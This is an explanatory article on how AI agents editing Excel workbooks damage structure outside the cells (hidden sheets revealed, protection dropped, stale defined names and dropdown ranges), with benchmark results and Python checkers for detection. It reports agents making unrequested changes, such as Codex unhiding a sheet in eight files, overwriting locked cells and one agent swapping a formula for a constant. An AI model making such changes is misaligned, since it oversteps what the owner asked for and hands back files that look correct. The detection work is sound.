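# Collateral damage to spreadsheet structure: how AI agents break names, validation, charts, pivot tables and macros, and how to detect it

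## What a workbook file holds besides its cells

A spreadsheet workbook is a file of one or more sheets, each a grid of cells that contain values or formulas. Workbooks in everyday office use also contain dropdown lists that limit what a colleague may type, charts, pivot tables (summary tables that Microsoft Excel builds from rows of data), labels for important cells, hidden sheets, protection settings, links to other workbooks, and macros, which are small programs inside the file. Nearly all of these depend on cells, and Excel keeps most of them consistent with the grid while a person edits the workbook there.

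AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) now edit such files on request, often with a short script that opens the workbook, sets a few cells and saves. The cells can be right while something else in the file changes. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) reports this in the output of Codex, OpenAI's agent. On the 50 easiest tasks in the paper's benchmark of Office edits, Codex got every requested edit right, but in eight of the resulting files, all of them spreadsheets, a sheet that was hidden in the original had become visible. A change like this, which was neither requested nor needed for the requested edit, is a *collateral change*. A check of the cells alone would miss it, because the file stores sheet visibility elsewhere.

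### A ZIP archive of parts

An .xlsx file is a ZIP archive. The Library of Congress notes in *XLSX Transitional (Office Open XML), ISO 29500* that you can usually see inside by changing the extension to .zip and opening the file with any archive program. Most of the files inside are XML, a text format that labels data with nested tags; a few are binary. Each file inside is called a *part*, and the whole archive is called the *workbook package*.

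A minimal package has three top-level folders, `_rels`, `docProps` and `xl`, and a file, `[Content_Types].xml`, that gives the type of every part. The workbook's content is in `xl`, which holds the workbook part (`workbook.xml`), a `worksheets` folder with one part per sheet, and other parts for things like cell styles.

Relationship files link the parts of a workbook. For each sheet, the workbook part lists a name, an internal number and a relationship ID such as `rId1`. A companion file, `xl/_rels/workbook.xml.rels`, pairs that ID with a path such as `worksheets/sheet1.xml`, which a program follows to find the sheet. Finding a chart takes more steps. The worksheet part has a drawing tag with its own ID, which the sheet's relationship file pairs with the path of a drawing part. The drawing part records where the chart sits on the sheet, and its relationship file gives the path of the chart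 part, which contains the cell ranges to plot. If any of these links is broken, a program that follows relationships can't reach the chart.

In the worksheet part, a cell with a formula usually has two entries, the formula and the result from the last calculation. The two can disagree, so the value of a cell can depend on which program reads it. In a file built for *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Excel recalculates and displays 57,299, while a text-extraction tool without a formula engine passes the stored 92,874 to a language model.

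### An example workbook, and where its components sit

A small invented workbook with three sheets serves as an example. Inputs has a 5% discount rate in B4 and a 20% tax rate in B5. The tax rate has a *defined name*, TaxRate, which is a label that can stand for a range, a constant or a formula and here refers to Inputs B5. Orders has twelve monthly amounts of 100 in C2:C13, a chart that plots them and a pivot table that sums them. The third sheet, Lists, is hidden, and its cells A2:A6 supply the five entries of a dropdown on Orders. One macro reads Inputs B5. Because of the macro, the file has the extension .xlsm, but the package works the same way.

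The table shows where each component is stored. Its sources are the file-format standard, as reproduced in docx4java's *SpreadsheetML Reference Material*, and Microsoft's *Structure of a SpreadsheetML document*.

| Component | Where it sits | Element or usual path | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined names | workbook part | `definedNames` | TaxRate = `Inputs!$B$5` |
| Sheet visibility | workbook part | `state` on the sheet's entry | Lists: `hidden` |
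| Workbook protection | workbook part | `workbookProtection` | none |
| Data validation (limits on what a user may enter) | worksheet part | `dataValidations` | dropdown on Orders from `Lists!$A$2:$A$6` |
| Conditional formatting (appearance that depends on a value or formula) | worksheet part | `conditionalFormatting` | none |
| Sheet protection | worksheet part | `sheetProtection` | none |
| Chart | own part, reached through a drawing part | `xl/charts/chart1.xml` | series `Orders!$C$2:$C$13` |
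| Pivot table | own part | `xl/pivotTables/pivotTable1.xml` | on Orders |
| Pivot cache (the pivot table's own copy of its source data) | own parts, one for the definition and one for the records | `xl/pivotCache/` | source `Orders!A1:C13` |
| External link (reference to another workbook, usually with the last values read from it) | own part | `xl/externalLinks/externalLink1.xml` | none |
| VBA project (the macro code) | own binary part | `xl/vbaProject.bin` | one macro, reads Inputs B5 |

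The workbook part lists pivot caches and external links by relationship ID, so each of them needs both its own part and an entry in that list. Print areas and print titles are defined names with reserved labels. Features that Microsoft added after the standard was settled often go into an *extension list*, an `extLst` element at the end of a part, which other software may ignore.

The last column matters most for what follows. Between them, the workbook part, a worksheet part, a chart part, a pivot cache part and the macro code store the addresses of the tax rate, the order amounts and the dropdown entries as text. The format doesn't link those addresses to the cells, so any program that edits the file has to keep them current.

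### Damage by re-saving

A *re-save* means loading a workbook into a program or library and writing the whole file out again. Some software rebuilds the file from the data it holds in memory, so the new file lacks anything the software can't represent.

The source code of openpyxl, a free Python library for Excel files, makes the process easy to follow. Version 3.1.5 is the current release, and openpyxl's reader goes through the package in a fixed order:

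1. It reads the list of content types and then the shared strings, a part in which Excel stores each distinct piece of text once.
2. It reads the workbook part and builds Python objects for the sheets, defined names, workbook protection, external links and pivot caches.
3. It reads the document properties, the theme and the styles.
4. It turns each worksheet part into a worksheet object. From the sheet's relationship file it then picks up comments, tables, drawings and pivot tables, and from the drawings it takes only charts and images.
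5. It assigns the defined names to the workbook or to individual sheets, and closes the original archive.

After the last step, the script works only with objects. When it saves, openpyxl's writer creates a new, empty ZIP archive and fills it from those objects, part by part. Nothing more comes from the original file unless the script loaded the workbook with the option `keep_vba`, which is off by default. With that option on, openpyxl keeps a complete copy of the old archive in memory, but it copies across only the parts whose paths match a short list, which includes the macro code, certain older drawings, form controls and custom ribbon buttons.

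The openpyxl *Tutorial* warns that the library does not read every possible item in a file, so shapes (text boxes, arrows, buttons drawn on a sheet) disappear when a script opens and saves an existing workbook. Shapes are the best-known loss, but not the only one. Microsoft's *2.1.7.61 Workbook*, which covers the related binary format .xlsb, lists slicer caches (the data behind panels of filter buttons), timelines and external data connections among the parts that a workbook part may relate to. The .xlsx format has counterparts to all three, and openpyxl's code for the workbook part has no line that reads or writes them.

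Smaller settings are also lost. Openpyxl's workbook writer builds the general workbook properties from a blank set, then fills in the date system and an internal code name. According to a comment in the code, the properties need "a mapping to the workbook for preservation".

Only some of these losses trigger a warning. In openpyxl 3.0, the drawing reader silently drops every image if Pillow, a separate image library, is not installed. openpyxl does warn when it drops an extension list. In *UserWarning*, a thread on the library's mailing list, Steve B. (2020) asked why openpyxl removed a conditional formatting extension that seemed to work well. The maintainer, Charlie Clark, answered that the extension was outside the standard and that the warning was "just a courtesy to users". That is reasonable for a programmer who watches the screen, but a warning in the log of an agent's script may never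 reach the person who gets the file.

The openpyxl library models a large share of the components in the table, and re-saving a workbook that has only those may do little harm. But it can't write back any component that it didn't read from the original file.

### Damage by moving cells

The other mechanism can occur even when no parts of the file are missing. It produces a *stale reference*, a cell address stored elsewhere in the file that was not updated when the cells it described moved.

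openpyxl stores a sheet's cells in one dictionary keyed by row and column number. The method `insert_rows` gives every cell at or below the insertion point a new row number. Merged ranges, validation rules, conditional formatting, tables, charts, the print area and defined names are separate attributes, and `insert_rows` doesn't change them. It doesn't rewrite formulas either, so a formula that summed C2:C13 still sums C2:C13 even if the data have moved.

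This is deliberate. The openpyxl developers state in *Inserting and deleting rows and columns, moving ranges of cells* that the library does not manage dependencies such as formulas, tables and charts, which they consider out of scope for a library concerned with the file format. Its method for moving a block of cells can adjust the formulas inside the block if the script requests it, but it does not update references to the block from other cells or from defined names. In Shukla and Clark's *How can I insert rows in Excel using openpyxl* (2025), Clark told a user whose linked formulas had broken after an insertion, "You'll need to build and manage your own dependency graph for this." A dependency graph is a map of which formulas rely on which cells, and few one-off scripts will contain one.

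In the example workbook, suppose a user asks for a new dropdown entry between the second and the third. A script inserts a row above row 4 on Lists and writes the entry into A4. The six entries are now in A2:A7, in the right order, but the validation rule on Orders still has `Lists!$A$2:$A$6` as its source. The new entry appears in the dropdown, so the edit looks successful at a glance. However, the last entry is now missing from the dropdown, and with strict validation Excel will reject it if somebody types it in. If the user had inserted the row in Excel, Excel would have extended the range to A7.

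### Why a cell comparison passes

A *cell comparison* checks only the values or formulas in the cells of two workbooks. It misses the loss of a slicer or a text box in a re-save, because these objects aren't stored in cells and the cell contents stay the same. After the insertion on Lists, a comparison against a correct reference file finds all six entries in the right place. It misses the fault, which is in an element outside the grid in the worksheet part of Orders.

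If a formula depends on the stale address, comparing cell values can still turn up a wrong number, but only after recalculating the workbook, because a stored result may date from before the edit. Comparing formula text doesn't help, since a formula that uses TaxRate reads the same whether the name points to the right cell or the wrong one. Recalculation usually won't reveal damage to dropdowns, charts and macros either, because they rarely feed a formula.

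A comparison script that loads both files with openpyxl also misses the slicer's removal, because openpyxl doesn't load the slicer from the original either.

### Comparing component listings

A *component listing* works better. It contains the settings of one component, extracted in a fixed order so that two versions can be compared. It should come directly from the XML in the package, not from the library that made the edit. The Python function below lists two components of the workbook part.

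```python
import zipfile
from xml.etree import ElementTree as ET

def listing(path):
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path) as z:
        root = ET.fromstring(z.read("xl/workbook.xml"))
    names = {("name", n.get("name"), n.get("localSheetId", ""), n.text)
             for n in root.iterfind(".//{*}definedName")}
    sheets = {("sheet", s.get("name"), s.get("state", "visible"))
              for s in root.iterfind(".//{*}sheet")}
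    return names | sheets

for line in sorted(listing("before.xlsm") ^ listing("after.xlsm")):
    print(line)
```

The loop prints every line that occurs in only one of the two files. The function fills in `visible` where a sheet has no `state` because the standard treats a missing `state` as `visible`.

Some differences between the starting file and the agent's output are part of the task, so a list of differences alone doesn't show whether the agent did damage. Wu and Wu therefore split each task into two sets of checks. Let *W₀* be the starting file and *W₁* the agent's output. Every target check *t* must succeed on the output, *t(W₁) = 1*, and every protected observation *q* must agree between the two files, *q(W₁) ≡ q(W₀)*. The sign ≡ stands for a comparison chosen for the task, and Wu and Wu state that it does not mean identical bytes. Because the baseline is the actual starting file,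 a peculiarity already in it does not count against the agent.

Row insertions call for a small addition, because there a protected setting may have to change in order to keep its meaning. The dropdown source should go from A2:A6 to A2:A7, and leaving it alone is the error. So the comparison runs as follows. Make the listing of the original, work out from the request which lines should change and how, and call the result the expected listing. Then make the listing of the edited file. Any line in it that the expected listing lacks points to a collateral change or a wrong update, and any expected line that it lacks points to a lost component or a missing update. For the new dropdown entry, with an invented output file that also reveals the hidden sheet, the relevant lines are these:

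| Line | Original | Expected | Edited file | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropdown source | `Lists!$A$2:$A$6` | `Lists!$A$2:$A$7` | `Lists!$A$2:$A$6` | expected change missing |
| Visibility of Lists | hidden | hidden | visible | collateral change |
| TaxRate | `Inputs!$B$5` | `Inputs!$B$5` | `Inputs!$B$5` | none |
| Chart series | `Orders!$C$2:$C$13` | `Orders!$C$2:$C$13` | `Orders!$C$2:$C$13` | none |

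The dropdown fault is the one that a plain before-and-after comparison would miss, because nothing about the rule has changed.

Comparing the packages part by part, instead of using the listings, produces many false alarms. When openpyxl re-saves a workbook, it removes the shared strings part and puts the text into the cells. It also leaves out the calculation chain, a record of the order in which Excel last calculated the cells, which Excel can rebuild. It renumbers charts, sheets and relationship IDs too, so `chart2.xml` may come back as `chart1.xml` with the same content. A listing should therefore identify a chart by its sheet and position, not by its file name. Renumbering may also have distorted some benchmark scores. The operator of WorkBuddy, another agent in Wu and Wu's study, blamed renumbered style identifiers for five failures on Word documents. Wu and Wu could not confirm this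 explanation from the stored records, but they concede that exact checks on identifiers or on the form of a formula may reject legitimate edits.

The comparison needs a copy of the original made before the edit, because openpyxl overwrites existing files without warning. It should also be tested before anyone relies on it. Wu and Wu tested the checks for their easiest tasks on three sets of 50 files. The checks rejected all 50 untouched starting files, which lacked the required change, and all 50 files that had the correct edit plus one unrelated change. They accepted all 50 correct reference files.

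## Hidden sheets and protection: eight edits that revealed a hidden sheet

Codex revealed a hidden sheet in eight spreadsheets from OfficeEditBench, a benchmark Wu and Wu released in September 2026. Each of its 170 tasks (50 easy, 70 medium and 50 hard) consists of existing Excel, PowerPoint or Word files and a request for a limited change to them. Wu and Wu scored one result per task from each of three products, Codex, WorkBuddy and ByteDance's assistant Doubao, for a total of 510 outcomes.

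### How OfficeEditBench scores an edit

Each task has what Wu and Wu call a contract. It sets out the updates the output must contain, the content and settings that must not change, and the objects, such as charts, that must remain editable in Office. Eight of the hard tasks also require the agent to ask for clarification. Target checks test the updates and preservation checks test the rest. Both count toward a score out of 100, but *strict acceptance* requires the output to pass every check.

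A target check can test more than whether a number is correct. In one medium task, WorkBuddy's output passed the recalculation and chart checks but failed two others, which required an editable formula and a result that updates when the source data change. WorkBuddy's operator explained that the agent had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant.

The table gives the number of outputs that met the full contract.

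| Tier | Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 43 | 29 | 42 |
| Medium | 70 | 37 | 35 | 44 |
| Hard | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are for hard tasks, each of which asks for three finished files, starts from workbooks with 160,000 to 220,000 rows, and typically involves 34 to 63 checks. Failing any one check is enough to reject the output. The products delivered valid files in 46 to 50 of the 50 hard tasks, with average scores between 43 and 52. But the check for changes to cells and formulas outside the task failed in 33 of 46 valid deliveries for WorkBuddy, 44 of 50 for Doubao and 35 of 49 for Codex.

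In the medium tier, 19 of WorkBuddy's 33 rejected outputs failed only one of the two kinds of check. Eight had a perfect target score and failed only on preservation, while 11 had a perfect preservation score and failed only on the target. The other 14 fell short on both.

### The eight files

Twenty of the easy tasks are spreadsheet edits, such as changing a date, an assumption or a formula. Codex and WorkBuddy both averaged 96 on them, but Codex met the full contract in 12 and WorkBuddy in 19. WorkBuddy lost 80 points on a single task, while Codex lost 10 points on each of eight. Wu and Wu's own test file also lost 10 points when they made both requested edits correctly and then overwrote one unrelated cell.

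The revealed sheet was called Lists in all eight files, like the hidden sheet in the example workbook. To confirm the change, Wu and Wu first compared hashes (short fingerprints of a file's contents) to check that their starting files were the ones recorded for the tasks. They then read the sheet's visibility both through a software library and directly in `xl/workbook.xml`. Both methods showed the sheet as hidden before the edit and visible after it, so a misreading by the library can't explain the result. The other structural features that the benchmark compares, including sheet order, merged ranges and hidden rows, had not changed.

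Wu and Wu call this a reproducible difference in state. They don't claim that the eight workbooks were unusable or that hiding the sheet again would fix every possible problem, and they don't name a cause. The Codex evidence for the easy tier consists of scores, check results and a model label, which don't show how the agent edited the files. A library re-save is not a safe default explanation, because openpyxl, for one, copies each sheet's stored state when it loads a workbook.

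The edits did not require unhiding the sheet, since WorkBuddy and Doubao passed all eight tasks with Lists still hidden. The rate at which Codex exposes hidden sheets may be higher than eight in 20, because some of the other 12 workbooks may not have had a hidden sheet.

### How much weight the results can bear

OfficeEditBench is a poor basis for ranking the three products, because Wu and Wu could not establish that the runs were matched. WorkBuddy delivered its file on the third attempt in one of the eight tasks and on the second in another. The Codex records for the easy tier don't show how the attempts were selected, and complete records of time and budget are missing. The benchmark also uses requests written for it instead of requests sampled from real users, and its reference answers are public.

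Some checks were also too strict. One Codex chart plotted January electricity as 20.075477 million megawatt-hours, which matched the approved figure exactly. The check rejected it because the reference file had rounded the figure to 20.0755. In another task, slide notes stated that the calculation excluded four cancelled flights, but they failed the check because they lacked a particular Chinese phrase meaning "already excluded".

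These problems barely affect the finding about Lists, which comes from reading the files directly before and after the edits. Nobody has tested how much the change matters to people who use such files. Wu and Wu propose a study, not yet done, in which two qualified reviewers would judge 72 outputs without knowing which product made them and would look at the eight Codex files as a separate set.

### Visible, hidden and very hidden

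An Excel sheet can be visible, hidden or `veryHidden`. A visible sheet has a tab at the bottom of the window. A hidden sheet has no tab, but a user can bring it back with the Unhide command. A `veryHidden` sheet is available only programmatically, according to docx4java's *ST_SheetState (Sheet Visibility Types)*. The Unhide dialog doesn't list it, so its owner normally needs a macro to show it again.

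People hide sheets to keep supporting material out of the way. Microsoft's *Hide or Unhide worksheets* explains that other sheets and workbooks can still refer to data on a hidden sheet. The Lists sheet in the example workbook is typical. It feeds a dropdown that works whether or not the sheet is visible. Other hidden sheets hold intermediate calculations, or figures that the author didn't want every reader to come across.

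Revealing a sheet doesn't change any result. But a colleague who has never seen the Lists sheet may think it is left over and delete it, and a workbook that goes to a client may now open with a tab of internal margins. The author chose what readers would see first, even though hiding a sheet doesn't protect confidential data.

The rubric of *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build financial spreadsheets, lists hidden sheets under potential dangers and calls for the builder to disclose and justify any exception. That makes sense for a new financial model, where a reviewer needs to see all the logic. In an existing workbook, the owner decides whether a sheet stays hidden. An agent that thinks a hidden sheet is risky can say so in its reply and leave it hidden.

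A check has to record each sheet's exact visibility state, because a yes-or-no test for "hidden" can miss a change from very hidden to hidden. In VBA, Excel's macro language, visible is −1, hidden is 0 and very hidden is 2. False is also 0, so setting `Visible = False` makes a sheet hidden, not very hidden. If a script unhides every sheet to work on it and then uses that setting to hide some of them again, any of those that were very hidden are now only hidden, and any user can unhide them from the menu.

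Occasionally a task requires an agent to make a sheet visible. Microsoft's *Hide sheets and use the xlVeryHidden constant in a macro* notes that a workbook must have at least one visible sheet. If a user asks an agent to delete the only visible sheet, the agent has to unhide another sheet or add a new one.

### What protection does

Excel has two settings that limit changes inside an open workbook. Workbook protection restricts changes to the set of sheets, and sheet protection restricts what a user can do on one sheet.

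The main option of workbook protection, `lockStructure`, stops users from moving, deleting, hiding, unhiding, renaming or inserting sheets, according to the text of the standard in Microsoft's *WorkbookProtection Class*. A password is optional, but Microsoft's *Protect a workbook* warns that without one, any user can switch the protection off.

Every cell format has a `locked` setting, which is on by default but has no effect until the owner protects the sheet. Microsoft's *Protect a worksheet* therefore tells users to unlock the cells that others may edit before protecting the sheet. A second setting, `hidden`, keeps a cell's contents out of the formula bar while the sheet is protected, as docx4java's *protection (Protection Properties)* explains. The cell still shows the formula's result. If an agent's edit removes the sheet protection, every formula the author hid this way becomes readable.

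The two flags are stored in `xl/styles.xml`, in the same entry as the cell's font and number format. In the worksheet part, the cell has a style number that points to this entry. A script that gives a cell a new format can therefore change its locked flag by accident.

The worksheet part does contain the `sheetProtection` element, with an attribute for each action. The attribute `sheet="1"` switches protection on. For the action attributes, Microsoft's *SheetProtection Class* defines 1 as "not allowed", which is easy to misread as "allowed". A checker should follow this definition rather than an example on the same page, which has `objects="1"` but describes the objects as editable.

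When an attribute is missing, its default applies, and not all attributes have the same default. The schema in docx4java's *sheetProtection (Sheet Protection Options)* blocks 11 actions by default: formatting cells, rows or columns, inserting or deleting rows or columns, inserting hyperlinks, sorting, filtering and using pivot tables. It allows selecting cells and editing objects or scenarios by default. A missing `formatCells` therefore means the same as `formatCells="1"`, but a comparison of the raw XML would report a difference even though the protection is the same.

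### Settings, not encryption

Hiding and protection both depend on the program that opens the file. The standard lets applications ignore workbook protection, and Microsoft's support page states that sheet protection "isn't intended as a security feature". The openpyxl page *Protection* warns that the data are not encrypted and that many free tools can modify them. Password encryption is a separate feature and, according to Microsoft's *Protection and security in Excel*, a way to stop other people from opening the file.

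Stevens (2024), in *Protected OOXML Spreadsheets*, examined a macro workbook with a protected sheet. Excel had hashed the password with a random value, using 100,000 rounds of SHA-512, and saved the result in the `sheetProtection` element. Guessing a password from such a hash is slow, but deleting the element unprotects the sheet without the password.

Protection may not stop an agent from changing a locked cell. Excel shows an error message when a person types into one, but a script that edits the file directly can overwrite it without any warning, even though the owner meant it to be left alone.

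### Comparing visibility and protection

The component listing for this section needs the order and exact state of the sheets, both protection elements with their defaults filled in, and the locked flag of each cell. This function reads them from the package:

```python
import posixpath, zipfile
from xml.etree import ElementTree as ET

RID = ("{http://schemas.openxmlformats.org/officeDocument/"
       "2006/relationships}id")
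BOOK = dict.fromkeys(["lockStructure", "lockWindows", "lockRevision"], "0")
SHEET = dict.fromkeys(
    ["sheet", "objects", "scenarios",
     "selectLockedCells", "selectUnlockedCells"], "0")
SHEET |= dict.fromkeys(
    ["formatCells", "formatColumns", "formatRows", "insertColumns",
     "insertRows", "insertHyperlinks", "deleteColumns", "deleteRows",
     "sort", "autoFilter", "pivotTables"], "1")

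def options(element, defaults):
    if element is None:
        return None
    plain = {"true": "1", "false": "0"}
    return defaults | {k: plain.get(v, v) for k, v in element.items()}

def protection(path):
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path) as z:
        def xml(part):
            return ET.fromstring(z.read(part))
        book = xml("xl/workbook.xml")
        rels = {r.get("Id"): r.get("Target")
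                for r in xml("xl/_rels/workbook.xml.rels")}
        locked = []
        for xf in xml("xl/styles.xml").iterfind("{*}cellXfs/{*}xf"):
            p = xf.find("{*}protection")
            locked.append(p is None or p.get("locked", "1") in ("1", "true"))
        sheets = book.findall("{*}sheets/{*}sheet")
        out = {("order",): [s.get("name") for s in sheets],
               ("workbook",): options(book.find("{*}workbookProtection"), BOOK)}
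        for s in sheets:
            name = s.get("name")
            part = posixpath.join("xl", rels[s.get(RID)]).lstrip("/")
            root = xml(part)
            out[name, "state"] = s.get("state", "visible")
            out[name, "protection"] = options(
                root.find("{*}sheetProtection"), SHEET)
            for c in root.iterfind(".//{*}c"):
                out[name, c.get("r"), "locked"] = locked[int(c.get("s", 0))]
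    return out

before, after = protection("before.xlsm"), protection("after.xlsm")
for key in sorted(before.keys() | after.keys()):
    if before.get(key) != after.get(key):
        print(key, before.get(key), "->", after.get(key))
```

A fuller version would also read the formats of whole rows and columns, the `hidden` flag on cells, and the workbook part's `fileSharing` element, which can hold a password for modifying the file. If an edit inserts a row, the cell addresses below it in the expected listing have to shift too, or the script will compare every flag below the new row with the wrong cell.

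Excel mixes a random value into each password hash, so setting the same password again produces a different hash. A changed hash is a reason to ask whether the password changed, and someone who knows the original password can check by recomputing the hash. A missing hash is more serious because anyone can then remove the protection.

You can detect changes to locked cells by comparing the original and edited files cell by cell, then looking up each changed cell's locked flag in the original. The flag in the edited file is unreliable because the same edit may have changed it.

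### The example workbook with protection

Suppose the owner of the example workbook protects the Inputs sheet with a password. Colleagues may still change the two rates, so B4 and B5 are unlocked, and they may format cells. The owner also locks the workbook structure. A user then asks an agent to raise the discount rate from 5% to 6%. In this invented output B4 contains 6%, as requested, but the listings differ in other places:

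| Line | Original | Expected | Edited file | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet order | Inputs, Orders, Lists | Inputs, Orders, Lists | Inputs, Orders, Lists | none |
| Visibility of Lists | hidden | hidden | visible | collateral change |
| Workbook structure | locked | locked | locked | none |
| Protection of Inputs | on, password | on, password | on, no password | collateral change |
| Formatting cells on Inputs | allowed | allowed | blocked | collateral change |
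| Locked flag of Inputs B4 | unlocked | unlocked | locked | collateral change |
| Locked cells with new contents | | none | A4, the label beside the rate | collateral change |

A check that tests only whether Inputs is still protected would pass this file. The agent's script removed the protection and put it back with only `sheet="1"`, which dropped the password and restored the default block on formatting cells. The script also gave B4, which holds the discount rate, a new percentage format with no `protection` entry. The cell therefore counts as locked, and the next colleague who tries to update the rate will get an error message.

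The first fault in the table is awkward to repair because the workbook structure is still locked. Excel disables the Hide command in that state, so a user who wants to hide the Lists sheet again has to remove the workbook protection first.

The label in A4 is a collateral change because the request didn't mention it. If the user had asked for a new label, the edit would have been legitimate even though the cell is locked. The agent should still say in its reply that it changed a locked cell, since the user would have had to unprotect the sheet to make that edit in Excel.

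## Defined names: a row insertion that changes what a name means

Sheet visibility and protection should normally stay the same through an edit, so any change is suspicious. But a defined name often has to change. TaxRate in the example workbook contains the address of a cell, and if the cell moves but the address isn't updated, every formula that uses the name gets the wrong number.

### How the file stores a name

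Each name has its own `definedName` element in the workbook part. The tax rate's element looks like this:

```xml
<definedName name="TaxRate">Inputs!$B$5</definedName>
```

The text inside a `definedName` element is the name's definition. For a constant, this is the value, such as the 6.2% sales tax in Microsoft's *DefinedName Class*. One name can also cover several ranges on different sheets, according to openpyxl's *Defined Names*. A formula that uses a name stores only the name itself. In docx4java's *Name Representation*, for example, the cell contains `SUM(value1,value2)`, and the two addresses appear only in the `definedName` elements.

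TaxRate works on every sheet because its element has no `localSheetId` attribute, which would limit the name to one sheet. The standard says this attribute identifies the sheet that displays data from an external reference, but Microsoft's *2.1.568 Part 1 Section 18.2.5, definedName (Defined Name)* explains that Office uses it to identify the sheet the name belongs to. The number is the sheet's position in the workbook's list of sheets, counted from 0, so `localSheetId="1"` means Orders.

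Two names can have the same label if their scopes differ. Microsoft's *Names in formulas* explains that a sheet-level name takes precedence over a workbook-level one on its own sheet. If Orders had its own TaxRate of 10%, formulas on Orders would use 10%, and formulas on other sheets would use the workbook-level 20%. If an edit then removed the sheet-level name, the formulas on Orders would switch to 20% without an error.

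The `hidden` attribute keeps a name out of the Name Manager, Excel's dialog for names. Solver, an optimisation add-in, may store its settings in hidden names, and Microsoft's *Hidden names found* warns that removing hidden names may keep add-ins and macros from working as expected. Excel stores print areas, print titles and filter ranges under reserved names that begin with `_xlnm.`.

### The TaxRate example

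Suppose Orders also has a cell with the formula `=1000*TaxRate`, which gives 200. A user asks an agent to add a 2% inflation rate in a new row above the discount rate. The agent's script calls openpyxl's `insert_rows(4)` on Inputs and writes the new rate into B4.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs B4 | 5% (discount) | 2% (inflation) |
| Inputs B5 | 20% (tax) | 5% (discount) |
| Inputs B6 | empty | 20% (tax) |
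| Definition of TaxRate | `Inputs!$B$5` | `Inputs!$B$5` |
| Result of `=1000*TaxRate` | 200 | 50 |

No cell shows an error, and the text of every formula is unchanged. A reviewer who looks at Inputs sees three correct rates beside the right labels. Using the address instead of the name wouldn't have helped, since openpyxl doesn't update `=1000*Inputs!B5` either. Chart ranges can become outdated in the same way, and the example's macro, which reads Inputs B5, now gets the discount rate.

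If the user inserts the row in Excel, the tax stays at 200. Excel adjusts cell references to follow the shifted cells, as Microsoft's *Insert one or more rows, columns, or cells in Excel for Mac* states, so TaxRate becomes `Inputs!$B$6`. The dollar signs don't prevent this because they matter only when someone copies or fills a formula, according to *Kale*, a paper about a prototype spreadsheet with safer references (Coblenz, Yim and colleagues, 2026).

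This example is constructed from the library's documented behaviour, not taken from an agent's output. But some agents have instructions that could lead to the same kind of error. *EfficientSkill* (2026) includes instructions for spreadsheet tasks in which the agent loads the workbook with openpyxl, does any row deletions in Python and saves. The accompanying inspection tool summarises sheets, dimensions, non-empty rows, formulas and values, but not defined names. The stricter instructions in *Skill Transfer* (2026) require the agent to reopen the saved workbook after every edit and look for faults including `#REF!`, Excel's error for an invalid reference. A search for error values would still miss the error in the TaxRate file, because the name there refers to a valid cell.

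### Where a reference should point after an edit

Like the dropdown source after the insertion on Lists, TaxRate is wrong because its reference didn't change. A check can catch this only if the expected listing contains the address where each reference should point after the edit.

For inserted rows the calculation is short. If an edit inserts *k* rows above row *i* of a sheet, each row number *r* in a reference to that sheet changes as follows:

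*r′ = r + k* if *r ≥ i*, otherwise *r′ = r*

The rule applies separately to the first and last row of a range. Inserting one row above row 4 moves TaxRate from row 5 to row 6 and expands a range on the same sheet from rows 2 to 13 to rows 2 to 14. If the new row is inserted directly above row 2 instead, the whole range shifts to rows 3 to 14 and does not include the new row.

Deleting rows in Excel moves references to later rows up and shortens any range that overlaps the deleted rows. If a reference has no rows left, Excel turns it into `#REF!`. If someone deletes the tax rate's row from the original workbook in Excel, TaxRate becomes `#REF!` and the formulas that use it show errors. After the same deletion in openpyxl, TaxRate still refers to B5, which is now empty. Excel treats an empty cell as zero in a multiplication, so the tax on 1,000 becomes 0, which is harder to notice than an error.

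The rule for insertions reproduces Excel's behaviour, which isn't always what the user wants. Someone who adds a new first month to a named range probably wants the name to include it, but Excel leaves it out. When Coblenz and colleagues asked five graduate students to predict what happens to a sum when a row is inserted directly above its range, all five got it wrong. For rows at the edge of a range, the expected listing should follow the user's request instead of the rule.

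Sorting is a harder case, because names in Excel and Google Sheets follow a cell when someone cuts and pastes it but not when a sort moves it. Coblenz and colleagues had 12 Google Sheets users average three named scores in a gradebook and later sort the rows. Seven ended up with a formula that used the wrong scores, and none of them fixed it. Two others avoided the problem by not using the names in the formula, and three made unrelated errors first. The study was small and its tasks were designed to provoke such faults, so it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary work, but it suggests that a person checking an agent's file may well miss a name that now refers to another row. A checker can find the right target after a sort by looking up an identifier from the named cell's original row, such as a student's name, in the sorted sheet.

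### What openpyxl leaves to the caller

openpyxl doesn't manage dependencies when a row is inserted or deleted. Its documentation leaves that to "client code", which here means the script the agent writes. In *How can I insert rows in Excel using openpyxl*, Clark wrote that openpyxl "won't ever" do this because of the complexity, and suggested that pycel, a library for Excel formulas, might help. The user had already objected that the workbook had too many linked formulas to update by hand.

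The policy is defensible because a complete update would have to cover every formula, name, rule and chart, including components that openpyxl doesn't read. But Aspose's *Insert or Delete Rows in an Excel Worksheet* states that the company's library updates references in other cells and worksheets, as Excel does, when a script adds or removes rows.

The openpyxl documentation recommends its formula translator for references to a block of moved cells. The translator won't repair TaxRate because it shifts only relative references, and openpyxl's guidance calls for absolute references, such as `$B$5`, in names. The script has to read the address from each workbook-level and sheet-level name, adjust it for the inserted rows and write it back. It also has to update formulas on every sheet, as well as the print area, print titles and filter range.

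Often the easiest solution is not to move anything. If the user doesn't mind where the inflation rate goes, it can go in row 6 of Inputs, which is free.

### Deleting and recreating a sheet

An agent may rebuild a sheet by deleting it and creating a new one with the same name. In Excel, this breaks any workbook-level name that refers to the old sheet. The name remains but contains `#REF!`, according to Better Solutions' *name manager deleting*, and the new sheet doesn't restore the reference. In *Reference sheet*, forum user sarfarazbutt had the same problem with formulas in a summary sheet, which kept returning errors even though the replacement sheets had the original names.

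Vogelaar (2024) points out in *Named Ranges* that nobody can reconstruct the old range from a name that has become `#REF!`, and that formulas, data validation or conditional formatting may still use the name. The lost address is in the original file and in any component listing made before the edit.

With openpyxl, the definition of a workbook-level name is plain text, and deleting the sheet it refers to doesn't change it. Once the script creates another sheet called Inputs, TaxRate works again and refers to B5 on the new sheet. If the layout has changed, TaxRate gives another wrong number without an error.

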